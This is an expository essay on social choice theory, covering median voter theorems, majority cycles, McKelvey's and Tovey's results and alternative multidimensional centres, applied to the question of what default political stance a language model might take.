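# Whether a Median Viewpoint Exists for a Language Model to Default To

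## What a median viewpoint is, and when one is sure to exist

People ask large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, political and moral questions such as whether abortion should be legal, how heavily to tax high incomes, and whether Catalonia should leave Spain. Hundreds of millions of people get answers to political questions this way, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). A model has to respond somehow, even if only by declining. Its default stance is the position it takes, or the way it answers, on a contested question when neither the user nor the operator (the business that built a product on the model) has asked for a particular one.

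Models already have different defaults. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 neutrally worded issues from the 2026 Swedish election, and counted a clear tendency when at least half of a model's responses to an issue fell into one category. OpenAI's GPT had a clear tendency on 84 issues, and on 77 of those it tended to write neutral or ambivalent texts. On 50 issues, most texts by xAI's Grok argued only in favour of the proposition, though they could lean left or right depending on the proposition. No model refused most requests on any issue.

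People who suggest that a language model default to the middle view may have quite different behaviours in mind. The suggestion is popular, and it sounds fair because it seems to favour nobody.

### What "take the middle view" can mean

Some people may want the model to state the median opinion, the position in the middle of public opinion. If asked about income tax, the model would then favor a moderate rate, which is still a position. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since the moderate views between left and right are a political position too. Timoneda applies the same idea in an audit of six assistants, recording whether an assistant takes any position separately from which position it takes. The audit counts an answer that commits to nothing as a refusal and a centrist answer as a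 stance. Any case for making the median the default therefore has to rest on something other than neutrality.

Another option is for the model to describe the spread of opinion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as some target population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Half of the residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want no change. An Overton model presents all three positions, whatever the percentages. A distributional model recommends each position as often as residents hold it, so one user in five hears only the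 least popular view.

Others mean that the model should treat all sides alike. Researchers test for this with pairs of opposite requests. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a judge compares a model's responses to matching "pro" and "con" requests on a topic, and scores how fully each response complies and how much it hedges. A model can pass without any information about public opinion.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard, under which a neutral answer should win as much approval as possible from the opposing sides, and equal approval from each. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues. Balanced answers, with one short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence on the trade-offs, averaged 0.69 approval from the more liberal side and 0.68 from the more conservative side, on a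 scale from 0 to 1. GPT's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 and 0.60.

A language model can state the median opinion only if one exists, but it can describe the spread of opinion or treat the sides alike however opinion is distributed.

### Black's median voter theorem

Political scientists approach that question through the spatial model, which represents people and positions as points in a space whose axes are issues and assumes that people prefer nearer positions. With one issue, the space is a line. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) describes the standard version. Each person has an ideal point, the position they like best. Their preferences are single-peaked if, of any two positions on the same side of that point, they prefer the nearer. Single-peakedness doesn't determine how they rank positions on opposite sides. For example, someone whose ideal tax rate is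 30% might prefer 50% to 20%, or the reverse. A stronger version of the model assumes that only distance matters, so this person would prefer 20%.

A position that beats every other position in a head-to-head majority vote is a Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such votes. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other.

Suppose that five people's ideal top rates of income tax are 10%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 70%. The median is 30%, with two people below it and two above. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if a committee has an odd number of members, and the options can be ordered so that every member's preferences are single-peaked, then the median ideal point is the Condorcet winner. The members could sit in one room, but *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces a passage in which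 they live scattered across the country, like parliamentary voters.

Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, goes through the proof for any number of voters. In a vote between the median, 30%, and a lower rate such as 25%, the person at 30% votes for 30%. So do the people at 40% and 70%, because both rates are below their ideal points and 30% is nearer. That gives 30% three votes out of five. Against a higher rate, the people at 10%, 25% and 30% form the majority for 30%. When the number of people, n, is odd, the median person and everyone on one side of that person always number at least (n + 1)/2, which is more than half.

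The table shows how some other rates fare against 30%, assuming that only distance counts. It also gives each rate's total distance from the five ideal points, in percentage points.

| Tax rate | Votes for it against 30% | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 of 5 | 125 |
| 25% | 2 of 5 | 80 |
| 30% (median) | n/a | 75 |
| 35% (mean) | 2 of 5 | 80 |
| 40% | 2 of 5 | 85 |
| 70% | 1 of 5 | 175 |

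Single-peaked preferences produce a full ranking as well as a winner. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) explains that if you remove the Condorcet winner and move everyone's lower choices up, the new median option beats all the others left, and repeating this ranks the rest. Miller shows that when people rank options only by distance from their favorite, the group's ranking is the same as the median person's. In this example, that ranking is 30%, 25%, 40%, 10%, 70%.

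### Why designers like the median

The median's first attraction is that no majority prefers anything else, as Black proved. Decades earlier, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) argued that the verdict of a ballot must be the median estimate, because a majority of voters would reject any other. If the median view on a tax rate were 30%, a company that made it the model's default could tell each critic that most people would vote against the critic's alternative. Galton, though, was writing about guesses at the weight of an ox, and the middle guess of 1,207 pounds was only 9 pounds too high. His argument about majorities also applies to contested values, but the argument from accuracy doesn't, because no measurement can show which tax rate is right.

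The economist Harold Hotelling observed in 1929 that Republicans and Democrats each tried to make their platform as much like the other's as possible (Miller reproduces the passage on a course page). In 1957, Anthony Downs turned this observation into a theory of elections in which two parties competing for a majority converge on the median voter's ideal point.

The median also minimises total distance. Raising the rate from 30% to 31% moves it a point further from three people and a point nearer to two, so the total rises from 75 to 76. Lowering it to 29% also raises the total to 76. Whether this is the right total to minimise is a matter of judgment, because it counts every point of distance equally, no matter whose it is, and the person at 70% ends up 40 points away. A designer who cared most about the person furthest from the answer would choose 40%, halfway between the two extremes.

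The median is also less sensitive to outliers than the mean. If the person at 70% comes to favour 95%, the mean rises from 35% to 40% and the median stays at 30%. *Statistical Investigations* quotes Galton's complaint that the average gives cranks a voting power "in proportion to their crankiness." But the median depends only on which side of it each person is on, so a mild dissenter and a furious one count the same.

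People also gain nothing by misstating their views, which is useful to anyone who works out the median from a survey. The person at 40% would like a higher result than 30%, but claiming to want 100% leaves the median where it was, and claiming to want 20% lowers it to 25%. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates a theorem that Hervé Moulin proved in 1980. It covers rules that count everyone equally and never pick a position when another would suit at least one person better and nobody worse. Of these, the generalized medians are exactly the rules under which nobody can gain by lying. A generalized median adds n − 1 fixed points to the n people's ideal points and takes the median of all of them.

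This result is weaker support for the middle than it may appear. With five people, there are four fixed points. If two are at each end of the scale, the rule returns the ordinary median. If all four are at 0%, it always returns the lowest of the five ideal rates, here 10%, and people still can't gain by lying. Majority support distinguishes the ordinary median from the other rules in this family.

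### What the theorem needs

Black's theorem applies only when the options have an agreed order on a single scale. Tax rates meet this condition because they are numbers, and so does the legal school-leaving age, one of the cases Vlek lists. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the guarantee doesn't extend to choices that differ in more than one dimension.

It also needs single peaks, which can be missing even when the order of the options is obvious. Suppose three people disagree about whether their country should stay out of a war, send a limited force or send a full one. The first ranks staying out first, a limited force second and a full force last. The second likes a limited force best, then a full one, then staying out. The third thinks half measures are worst, and ranks a full force first, staying out second and a limited force last. Staying out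 then beats a limited force by two votes to one, a limited force beats a full one by two to one, and a full force beats staying out by two to one. Social choice theorists call this a majority cycle, and it leaves no Condorcet winner. Rearranging the options on the line won't help, because when preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle one of three options last, and here each option is last on somebody's list. Vlek quotes Black as writing that the lack of a winning motion "is by no means exceptional".

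The population also has to stay fixed. If two people who favour 60% join the original five, the median moves from 30% to 40%. *Political Bias in AI* (2025) quotes the blogger Philosophy Bear, who asks whether an unbiased system would hold the views of the median American or the median living human, and remarks that these are "just different political positions."

A less important condition is that the number of voters be odd. Miller shows that with an even number, every point from one of the two middle ideal points to the other is unbeaten, but no point beats all the rest unless the two coincide. This can happen in the imaginary city with the car-free streets, where exactly half of the residents want broad expansion. If those who want no change prefer expansion with exemptions to broad expansion, the vote between the two kinds of expansion is a tie. In a large population the two middle people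 usually hold similar views, so the gap between them hardly matters, but it matters a great deal when no one holds a view near the middle.

### A median where almost nobody stands

In a hypothetical group of 101 people, 50 want a top tax rate of 10%, 50 want 80% and one wants 45%. If each person again prefers whichever rate is closer to their own, every condition of Black's theorem holds, and the Condorcet winner is 45%, even though only one person ranks it first. It beats 10% by 51 votes to 50 with the support of everyone who wants 80%, and it beats 80% by the same margin with the support of everyone who wants 10%.

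Most of the reasons for choosing the median are much weaker here. The sum of distances is 3,500 points at 45% and 3,535 at either camp's rate, a difference of 1%. Outliers still can't pull the median towards them, but if the person in the middle comes to favour 70%, the median moves to 70% too. Two new arrivals in the high-tax camp would move it from 45% to 80%. If the lone moderate leaves instead, every rate from 10% to 80% is unbeaten, and majority rule gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

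A model that states the median opinion of this population recommends 45%, a rate that 100 of the 101 people would not have chosen. A model that describes the spread reports two equal camps with almost nobody between them, and a model that treats the sides alike makes the case for 10% and the case for 80% with the same care. Stray and colleagues provide some evidence on how people receive this last kind of answer, using issues they chose because American opinion on them is most divided. Approval of balanced answers was usually only a little lower than approval of answers from the reader's own side, by less than 10% on average. On abortion it was 26% lower among conservatives, which the researchers attributed to disapproval of including the other side at all. None of the eight kinds of answer in the study argued for a compromise, so it remains unknown whether people in two hostile camps would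 accept a median answer as fair or see it as one more opinion they disagree with.

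## Proofs that two or more issues usually leave no median

Black's theorem covers one issue at a time, but people who want a language model to hold middle views usually mean views on many issues. In the spatial model, adding a second issue turns the line into a plane, so each position is a pair of numbers. A Condorcet winner can still exist on the plane, but usually only if the ideal points balance around it in every direction, which almost never happens. Without a Condorcet winner, a majority will prefer some other position to any that a designer picks.

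### A cycle among three people

Suppose that A, B and C disagree about income tax and immigration. Each issue has a scale on which higher numbers mean higher taxes or more immigration. Zero is A's position, so negative numbers are possible. A's ideal point is (0, 0). B wants much higher taxes and the same immigration, so B's ideal point is (4, 0). C wants somewhat higher taxes and a good deal more immigration, so C's is (2, 3). Between any two positions, each person prefers the one with the shorter straight-line distance to their ideal point.

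Each issue has a clear median when considered separately. The median on tax is 2, because C's position is between A's and B's. The median on immigration is 0, the position A and B share. The issue-by-issue median is therefore (2, 0), and no proposal that changes only one issue can win a majority against it.

A proposal that changes both taxes and immigration can defeat (2, 0). A and C prefer (1.5, 0.5) to (2, 0) because it gives A lower taxes and C more immigration. B and C then prefer (2, 0.6) to (1.5, 0.5). But A and B don't want the extra immigration, so they prefer (2, 0) to (2, 0.6), and the group is back where it began.

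| Position | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| (2, 0.6) | 2.09 | 2.09 | 2.40 |

This is a majority cycle, like the one about sending troops to a war. That cycle needed somebody who disliked half measures, whereas everyone here likes compromise. Each person's preferences have a single peak along any straight line through the plane, so Black's theorem would apply if all the options were on one such line.

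### Why the median has to be in the middle in every direction

A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side, with points on the line counted on neither side. With three people, that means at most one person on each side. The lines through A and B, A and C, and B and C all qualify, since each leaves only one person off the line. So does any line that passes through one person and between the other two.

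With an odd number of people, a position that is off even one median line loses to some other position. Miller's proof compares the position with the nearest point on that line. Fewer than half of the people are on the position's side of the line. The rest are on the line or beyond it, so they are all closer to that point than to the position, and they form a majority. For example, the nearest point to (2, 0) on the line through A and C is about (0.62, 0.92), which A and C both prefer.

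A position on every median line can't lose to a rival. The median line at right angles to the line connecting the two positions passes through the original one, and more than half of the people are either on that median line or on the side away from the rival. All of them prefer the original position. So with an odd number of people, a position is a Condorcet winner exactly when every median line passes through it. The median lines AB, AC and BC form a triangle and have no point in common, so A, B and C have no Condorcet winner anywhere in the plane.

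In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out how people must be arranged for a winner to exist. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates his theorem, which assumes a finite number of people with smooth preferences, at most one of whom has an ideal point at the position in question. Under these assumptions, no majority wants to make a small move away from the position if and only if everyone whose ideal point is elsewhere can be paired so that the two people in each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions.

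If people care only about how far a position is from their own, the two people in each pair must be on opposite sides of the position, on a straight line through it, but they can be at different distances from it. For example, if one person is at (0, 0), one pair is at (−2, 0) and (3, 0), and another pair is at (0, −1) and (0, 4), then (0, 0) is the Condorcet winner.

Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich proved in 1972 that when an unbeaten position c exists, one position beats another exactly when it is closer to c. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller 1989) gives a short proof. It uses the line halfway between the two positions, at right angles to the line connecting them. The median line parallel to this halfway line passes through c, so a majority is on c's side of the halfway line and votes for the position on that side. The group therefore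 ranks positions as a person at c would, so majority rule has no cycles, just as on a line.

With three people, Plott's condition requires all three ideal points to lie on one straight line. If C were at (2, 0), between A and B, C's ideal point would be the Condorcet winner. But suppose C wants slightly more immigration and is at (2, 0.1) instead. A and B prefer (2, 0) to C's new ideal point, A and C prefer (1.99, 0.05) to (2, 0), and B and C prefer (2, 0.1) to (1.99, 0.05). C's move of a tenth of a point has created a cycle and left the group with no Condorcet winner.

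### Exceptions to the rule

A median can still exist if some people have identical views. McKelvey and colleagues show this with five people, two of whom have the same ideal point. Suppose two newcomers, both with the ideal point (2, 1) inside the triangle, join A, B and C from the original example. Any line that misses (2, 1) has both newcomers and at least one of the original three on the same side, which is at least three of the five people. Every median line must therefore pass through (2, 1), and that point is the Condorcet winner even though the other three people are not symmetric around it. A large enough bloc could also give a country a median, but its members would have to agree exactly on every issue in the space.

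A very large population needs a similar balance to a small one if nobody is exactly at the proposed median. McKelvey and colleagues treat the population as continuous and consider cones with their tips at the proposed median. For every cone, the share of people who want to move into it must equal the share who want to move into the opposite cone. They conclude that this balance would also be rare.

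An unbeaten position is more likely to exist when the number of people is even. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, proved that with an odd number of people, two issues are enough to leave no unbeaten position for almost all combinations of smooth preferences, while with an even number it takes three. Tovey (1991), in *The Instability of Instability*, dealt with the remaining case of two issues and an even number of people, where two or four people always have an unbeaten position. If people's ideal points are independent random draws from a non-degenerate distribution, the chance that an unbeaten position exists falls quickly as the group grows and is below 1% for 22 people.

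An unbeaten position may also have little support. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) describes four people who have five options and need three votes to replace one with another. Everyone ranks the same option third, and the other four options form a cycle. The third-ranked option ties two to two with each of the others, so it neither beats nor loses to any of them. It stays if it is already in place, but otherwise no majority will vote to adopt it.

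### McKelvey's theorems

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that the cycles can extend far from the middle, so majority rule doesn't exclude even extreme positions. His proof assumes that there are two or more issues, that everyone prefers positions nearer their own, and that every position loses to some other by majority vote. Under these conditions, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any position to any other, with each position beating the one before it.

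*Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, an online explanation of the 1976 paper, quotes McKelvey's remark that such a procedure can end at any point, "even at Pareto dominated ones". A position is Pareto dominated if some alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody.

McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to preferences that aren't based on straight-line distance. People's preferences need only be continuous (a tiny change in a position makes only a tiny difference to how much they like it), and no two people may have the same preferences throughout even a small region. Virtually every position is then in the same cycle, unless extremely restrictive conditions hold at the boundary of the set of cycling positions.

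The theorem also covers other voting rules under which one side always wins when people divide into two camps, such as weighted votes that can never tie. A designer who gives up on finding a single winner could instead keep every position that can beat all the others through some chain of votes. McKelvey concluded that this fallback is useless because it eliminates almost no positions.

The proof is easiest to follow using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. For A, B and C, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside their triangle, centred at about (2, 1.07) with a radius of about 1.07. If there is a Condorcet winner, all the median lines pass through it and the yolk's radius is zero. The larger the radius, the further the population is from having a true median.

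Median lines work like mirrors. Draw any line through a position, and find the median line at right angles to it. The position loses to everything between itself and its mirror image on the other side of the median line, and beats everything beyond the image. The proof then has three steps:

1. If there is no Condorcet winner, at least three median lines just touch the edge of the yolk, since otherwise a smaller circle would do. Wherever a position is, at least one of these lines has the position and the yolk's centre on the same side. The position's mirror image in that line is further from the centre than the position is, and a point just short of the image beats the position.
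2. Repeating this takes the group as far from the centre as you like, with a majority in favour of every move.
3. A point that is far enough out loses to any position you care to name. To reach a chosen target, keep moving outwards until the target beats the latest point, then propose the target.

Here are the first moves from (2, 0), the issue-by-issue median:

| Votes taken | Position | Majority for the move | Distance from the yolk's centre |
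|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | n/a | 1.07 |
| 1 | (−0.7, 1.8) | A and C | 2.80 |
| 2 | (4.1, 4.9) | B and C | 4.37 |
| 3 | (4.1, −4.8) | A and B | 6.23 |

After three votes, the group has reached a position that all three people like less than the one they started with. Each vote made two of them slightly better off and the third much worse off. The next proposal could be (2, 0) again, which would win unanimously.

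### What Schofield proved

Norman Schofield published a theorem in 1978 that people often confuse with McKelvey's. McKelvey's path has to jump over median lines. Miller points out that if the position can only slide continuously, the majority behind each move disappears when the position reaches the median line. Starting from (2, 0.6), A and B both gain as immigration falls gradually, until the position reaches (2, 0), on the line between them. They both lose if it slides any lower. A jump from (2, 0.6) to (2, −0.5) would still win their votes, because (2, −0.5) is closer to both of them.

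With two issues, the ban on jumps keeps the path more or less inside the triangle, but more issues give it more room. Schofield showed that for almost all combinations of smooth preferences, cycles are dense (some pass arbitrarily close to any position) once there are at least three issues and an odd number of people, or at least four issues and an even number. So two issues are normally enough to eliminate the median, but dense cycles take more.

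### Whether "anything can happen"

Some political scientists took these theorems to mean that majority rule has no regularities. Fiorina and Shepsle report the view that "anything can happen" and argue that it exaggerates the difference between having an equilibrium and lacking one. We can measure that difference with the yolk.

A position beats any other position that is more than two radii further from the yolk's centre. If the radius were zero, every median line would pass through the centre, and the closer position would always win. In general, a median line can miss the centre by up to one radius. Shifting a line by some distance shifts a point's reflection across it by twice as much, so the boundary between winning and losing can shift by at most two radii.

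In the example, twice the yolk's radius is about 2.14. The centre of the yolk therefore beats every point more than 2.14 away from it, and (2, 0) beats every point more than 3.21 from the centre.

This limits how far a series of votes can move the group. Feld and colleagues show that if the group starts at distance d from the centre and the yolk has radius r, then after k votes it can be at most d + 2kr from the centre. For the path in the table, the limits after one, two and three votes are 3.21, 5.35 and 7.49.

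When C was at (2, 0.1), almost in line with A and B, the yolk's radius was only 0.05. McKelvey's theorem applies in full to that group too, but moving from the yolk's centre to a point five units away would take at least 50 votes, whereas the original group could move that far in as few as three. A tiny departure from symmetry is enough to leave no Condorcet winner, but the tendency of majority votes to stay near the centre weakens only gradually as the yolk grows.

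Moving inwards is much easier than moving outwards. Feld and colleagues show that one vote can take the group from anywhere outside the yolk to a point inside it, and that two votes can take it to any position closer to the centre than the current one. Moving outwards at close to the maximum speed requires proposing positions on alternate sides of the space, with ever larger jumps.

A rule against large jumps makes it much harder for a series of votes to move the group far from the centre. In an example with a yolk radius of 1 and a limit of 6 units on each move, a vote can take the group 2 units further out if it starts 2 units from the centre. The most a vote can add is about 0.6 units if the group starts 10 units out, and about 0.2 if it starts 30 units out. If voters know the full agenda in advance and plan ahead, the final position can be at most four yolk radii further out than the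 starting position. The uncovered set (the positions that can beat any other directly or through one intermediate position) also lies within four radii of the yolk's centre.

McKelvey described a chair who can steer a committee wherever the chair likes by choosing what it votes on. That is a smaller concern for a language model, because nobody will put its default stance through a long series of referendums. The main concern is that, whatever default a company chooses, a critic can usually find an alternative that a majority prefers. If there were a median, the company could cite Black's theorem to reply that no such alternative exists.

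How much that matters depends on the size of the yolk. If its radius is small and the company picks its centre, every alternative that a majority prefers is close to that centre, and might differ by no more than a phrase in the model's answer. In the example, the yolk covers 60% of the triangle, and some very different policies beat its centre. One is (2, −1), which A and B prefer even though it cuts immigration below the level either of them wants.

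### Why a large population isn't enough

A group of three is an unusually difficult case, and we might expect the yolk to shrink when there are millions of people. *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk* (Tovey, 1990) gives a nearly complete account of when it does. Tovey treats the population as a random sample from an underlying distribution of ideal points and studies how the yolk changes as the sample grows.

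A distribution is strictly centered if it has a central point such that any straight line missing that point has less than half of the distribution on the side away from it. If the distribution is strictly centered, the yolk's radius tends to zero with probability 1, and its centre settles on the central point. This holds for any number of issues. The normal distribution is strictly centered, and so are distributions spread evenly over a ball or a cube. These include most of the populations that theorists use.

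For a wide range of other distributions over two or more issues, the yolk doesn't shrink to a point. Tovey proved that being strictly centered is necessary as well as sufficient for it to do so if the distribution has positive density throughout some region of the space, however small, or puts some of the population at each of three points that aren't in a line.

Suppose A, B and C are camps of a million people each instead of individuals. Any two camps outnumber the third, so the same three positions still beat one another in the same order, by two million votes to one million. The yolk's radius is still 1.07. Tovey gives a similar example, in which each person is equally likely to be at any corner of an equilateral triangle. If the corners are 1 unit from the middle, the yolk's radius approaches 0.5 as the population grows.

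The yolk might not settle in one place as the sample grows. Tovey considers a population whose members are equally likely to be at each corner of a square with sides of length 1. In a large sample, the yolk is usually the largest circle that fits inside one of the two triangles made by cutting the square along a diagonal, and its radius is about 0.29. Small chance differences in the sample determine which triangle it is in, so adding people can move it from one side of the square to another. A company that located its default by surveying such a population could get a noticeably different centre from each new survey, even with very large samples.

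The theorem also describes only what happens as the number of people grows large. For an even spread over the same square, Tovey showed that with 600 people the probability of a radius above 0.2 is below 0.000064, but the bound is too loose to be useful for 100 people. A radius of 0.2 is also not small in a square 1 unit wide.

Whether real populations are centered is an empirical question. Tovey warns against concluding that a large electorate removes the problem, since some data, such as the triangular pattern in the US Congress of the 1960s, suggest otherwise. In the 1991 paper, Tovey describes one set of US Senate data as apparently consistent with a centered distribution, but doubts that real groups are ever perfectly centered.

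Perfect balance matters less if people ignore small improvements. In one model in the 1991 paper, people vote for a change only if it brings the outcome closer to their ideal point by at least some minimum amount. If the distribution is centered, then for any minimum above zero, the probability that some position is stable tends to 1 as the population grows. If it isn't centered, the same is true for any minimum larger than the distribution's yolk radius.

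This may describe people's attitudes to a model's answers fairly well, since few would campaign to replace a default with one they can barely tell apart from it. For the three camps, though, the theorem guarantees stability only if people ignore improvements of up to 1.07 units, which is more than half the distance from A's camp to (2, 0).

### When people care about different issues

Many of these results, including the limits based on the yolk, assume straight-line distance, and so assume that everyone gives the issues the same relative importance. If people weigh the issues differently from one another, there may be no median even when their positions line up perfectly.

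If three people are at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4) on the same two scales and weight both issues equally, (2, 2) is the Condorcet winner. But it loses to (1.5, 2.5), which has lower taxes and more immigration, if the person at (0, 0) cares three times as much about tax as about immigration and the person at (4, 4) cares three times as much about immigration as about tax. With weights of 3 and 1, the sum of weighted squared differences for each of these two people is 16 at (2, 2) but only 13 at (1.5, 2.5). Each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, and together they outvote the person at (2, 2).

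Plott's condition already allows for people giving issues unequal weights, because it is about the directions in which people want to move, and those directions depend on the weights. Symmetric opinions are therefore not enough for a median to exist if people on opposite sides have different priorities.

Unequal weights can also produce cycles when the central position still wins. In *Radial Symmetry Does Not Preclude Condorcet Cycles If Different Voters Weight the Issues Differently*, Potthoff (2022) considers an infinite population spread evenly over a square, with both issues running from −10 to 10. Every line through the middle divides the population in half. With equal weights, the position closer to the middle always wins, so cycles are impossible.

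But suppose that half of the people at every point in the square care only about the first issue, and the other half only about the second. Then (1, 7) beats (3, −7), which beats (−9, 5), which beats (1, 7), each time by 55% to 45%. The cycle remains if everyone cares about both issues but gives one ten times the weight of the other, but the closest vote is then 50.3% to 49.7%.

A small minority with unusual priorities can be enough to produce a cycle. In another of Potthoff's examples, 88% of the population weight the issues equally, 6% care only about the first and 6% only about the second. The positions (−3, 9), (7, 7) and (5, −9) still form a cycle, but one of the majorities is just 50.04%. Potthoff says that such examples were hard to construct, and most depend on people who care about almost nothing except one issue.

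In all of these examples, the exact middle of the square would beat the three cycling positions if it were available, because the people with each set of priorities are spread symmetrically around it. But the other positions have no consistent ranking. A company that couldn't use the exact middle and chose the nearest available position might choose one that loses to a position further from the middle. A survey that asked people for their opinions, but not how much each issue matters to them, would not reveal this.

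## Substitute definitions of the centre, and why they disagree

On a single issue, the median wins every majority vote, minimises the total distance to people's ideal points, and has as many people on one side as on the other. With two or more issues, different points have these properties, and usually no point wins every majority vote. A designer who still wants a central position has to decide which property matters most.

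### Four centres for the same three people

A, B and C, the three people who formed a cycle over tax and immigration, have ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3). Their issue-by-issue median is (2, 0), and no proposal that changes only one issue can beat it.

But this median depends on what counts as an issue. Suppose a survey asks about x + y and y − x instead of tax (x) and immigration (y). The sums for A, B and C are 0, 4 and 5, with a median of 4. The differences are 0, −4 and 1, with a median of 0. The only position with a sum of 4 and a difference of 0 is (2, 2).

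The mean is (2, 1), and it minimises the sum of squared distances, so people far from it have more influence on it. Even on a single issue, the mean has none of the median's three properties unless opinion balances around it. Its advantage is that it stays the same whichever of these two pairs of questions the survey asks.

The geometric median minimises the sum of ordinary distances, as the median does on a line. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the point where everyone's pulls cancel out, if each person pulls towards their ideal point with equal force at any distance. Three equal pulls cancel when they are 120 degrees apart, which for A, B and C happens at about (2, 1.15). If C's ideal point moved to (2, 30), the geometric median would stay where it is, but the mean would move to (2, 10).

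The halfspace median generalises the idea of having half of the people on each side. Any line through a position divides the people into two groups, with anyone on the line counted in both. The position's Tukey depth, named after the statistician John Tukey, is the size of the smallest group that any such line can produce, and the halfspace median is the deepest position. Every point in the triangle ABC has a depth of 1, because some line through it leaves only one person on one side. Every point outside the triangle has a depth of 0, so the halfspace median is the whole triangle.

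*Optimal Algorithms for Geometric Centers and Depth* (2019) connects depth with majority voting. With an odd number of people, a Condorcet winner has a depth of half the group, rounded up, which would be 2 for A, B and C. Every group has a point with a depth of at least n/(d + 1), where n is the number of people and d the number of issues. For three people and two issues that minimum is 1, which is the depth of the deepest point for A, B and C.

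| Centre | Position | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-by-issue median | (2, 0) | 7.00 | 17.00 |
| Issue-by-issue median of x + y and y − x | (2, 2) | 6.66 | 17.00 |
| Mean | (2, 1) | 6.47 | 14.00 |
| Geometric median | (2, 1.15) | 6.46 | 14.07 |
| Halfspace median | whole triangle | n/a | n/a |

A and B prefer (2, 0) to the other three points in the table, because those points have the same tax but more immigration. However, (2, 0) loses to (1.5, 0.5), so it isn't a safe choice.

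### Whoever chooses the issues moves the median

The issue-by-issue median moved from (2, 0) to (2, 2), although nobody changed their mind. In a real survey, the sum might correspond to asking how far policy should move on both issues together, and the difference to asking which of the two should move further. Neither pair of questions represents what A, B and C want more accurately, because the straight-line distances between positions are the same in both descriptions.

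Smaller changes to the questions also move the median. It is about (2.59, 0.65) if the two issues are x + y/4 and y − x/4, and about (1.41, 0.65) if they are x − y/4 and y + x/4. A designer who wanted a higher or lower tax could get it by adding a little of the immigration issue to the tax question or subtracting a little from it.

Even the order of the questions can change the result. If the group settles the sum first, at 4, and then the tax level, it ends up at (2, 2). If it settles the tax level first, at 2, and then the sum, it ends up at (2, 0). *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019) shows that when the sum comes first, the result is the same whether the second vote is on tax, on immigration or on the difference.

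Gershkov and colleagues' main example of recasting is the US Congress, which in 1974 switched from setting its budget through separate votes on spending to voting on the total first. Many people expected smaller deficits, but the paper shows that the change can raise or lower the total, depending on how opinion is distributed. For A, B and C, the total rises from 2 to 4.

They also ask when recasting leaves people better off, measuring welfare by the average squared distance from people's ideal points. The mean minimises this distance, so a good choice of issues brings the issue-by-issue median close to the mean. For A, B and C, (2, 0) and (2, 2) are equally good because each is one unit from the mean. The median at (2.59, 0.65) is better than both, with a sum of squared distances of 15.4 instead of 17.

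In a very large population, if opinions on two issues are independent, the original issues are usually not the best to vote on. Some small mixing of the issues improves welfare whenever opinion on each issue has a single peak and the median is between that peak and the mean. If opinion is also distributed the same way on both issues, voting on their sum and difference is often better still. In one example, most people are near the bottom of each scale and a few are far up it (an exponential distribution with a mean of 1). Voting on the original issues gives an outcome of 0.69 on each issue, while voting on the sum and difference gives about 0.84.

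Voting on the sum and difference does not always bring the result closer to the mean. In another example, 40% of people are at 0 on each issue, 30% are at 0.45 and 30% are at 1. The median is 0.45 and the mean is 0.435, but voting on the sum and difference gives 0.5 on each issue, which is further from the mean.

The stakes are limited under this measure of welfare, because the average squared distance is never more than twice its minimum, whatever the distribution and choice of issues. If opinions on the two issues are independent and have the same log-concave distribution (the logarithm of its density never curves upwards), voting on the sum and difference keeps the average squared distance within about 14% of the minimum. However, two positions with similar average distances can be very different policies, as (2, 0) and (2, 2) are.

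The mean, the geometric median and the halfspace median avoid this problem because they don't move when a designer rotates the axes. The geometric median has a related problem, because it depends on how much a point of immigration counts relative to a point of tax. If a point of immigration counted double, the geometric median would move from (2, 1.15) to (2, 0.58), while the issue-by-issue median would stay at (2, 0).

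### If people add up their differences

Everything so far assumes that people judge a position by its straight-line distance from their own. They might instead add up how far it is from their own on each issue. This total is called city-block distance because it is how far you would walk between two points on a grid of streets. Humphreys and Laver (2009), in *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria*, argue that if people judge positions this way, the issue-by-issue median can be unbeaten after all.

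The proposal (1.5, 0.5) beat (2, 0) because A and C were both closer to it in straight-line distance. In city-block distance, A is 2 away from both positions and C is 3 away from both, so they are indifferent. B is 2 away from (2, 0) and 3 away from (1.5, 0.5), so B votes against the change.

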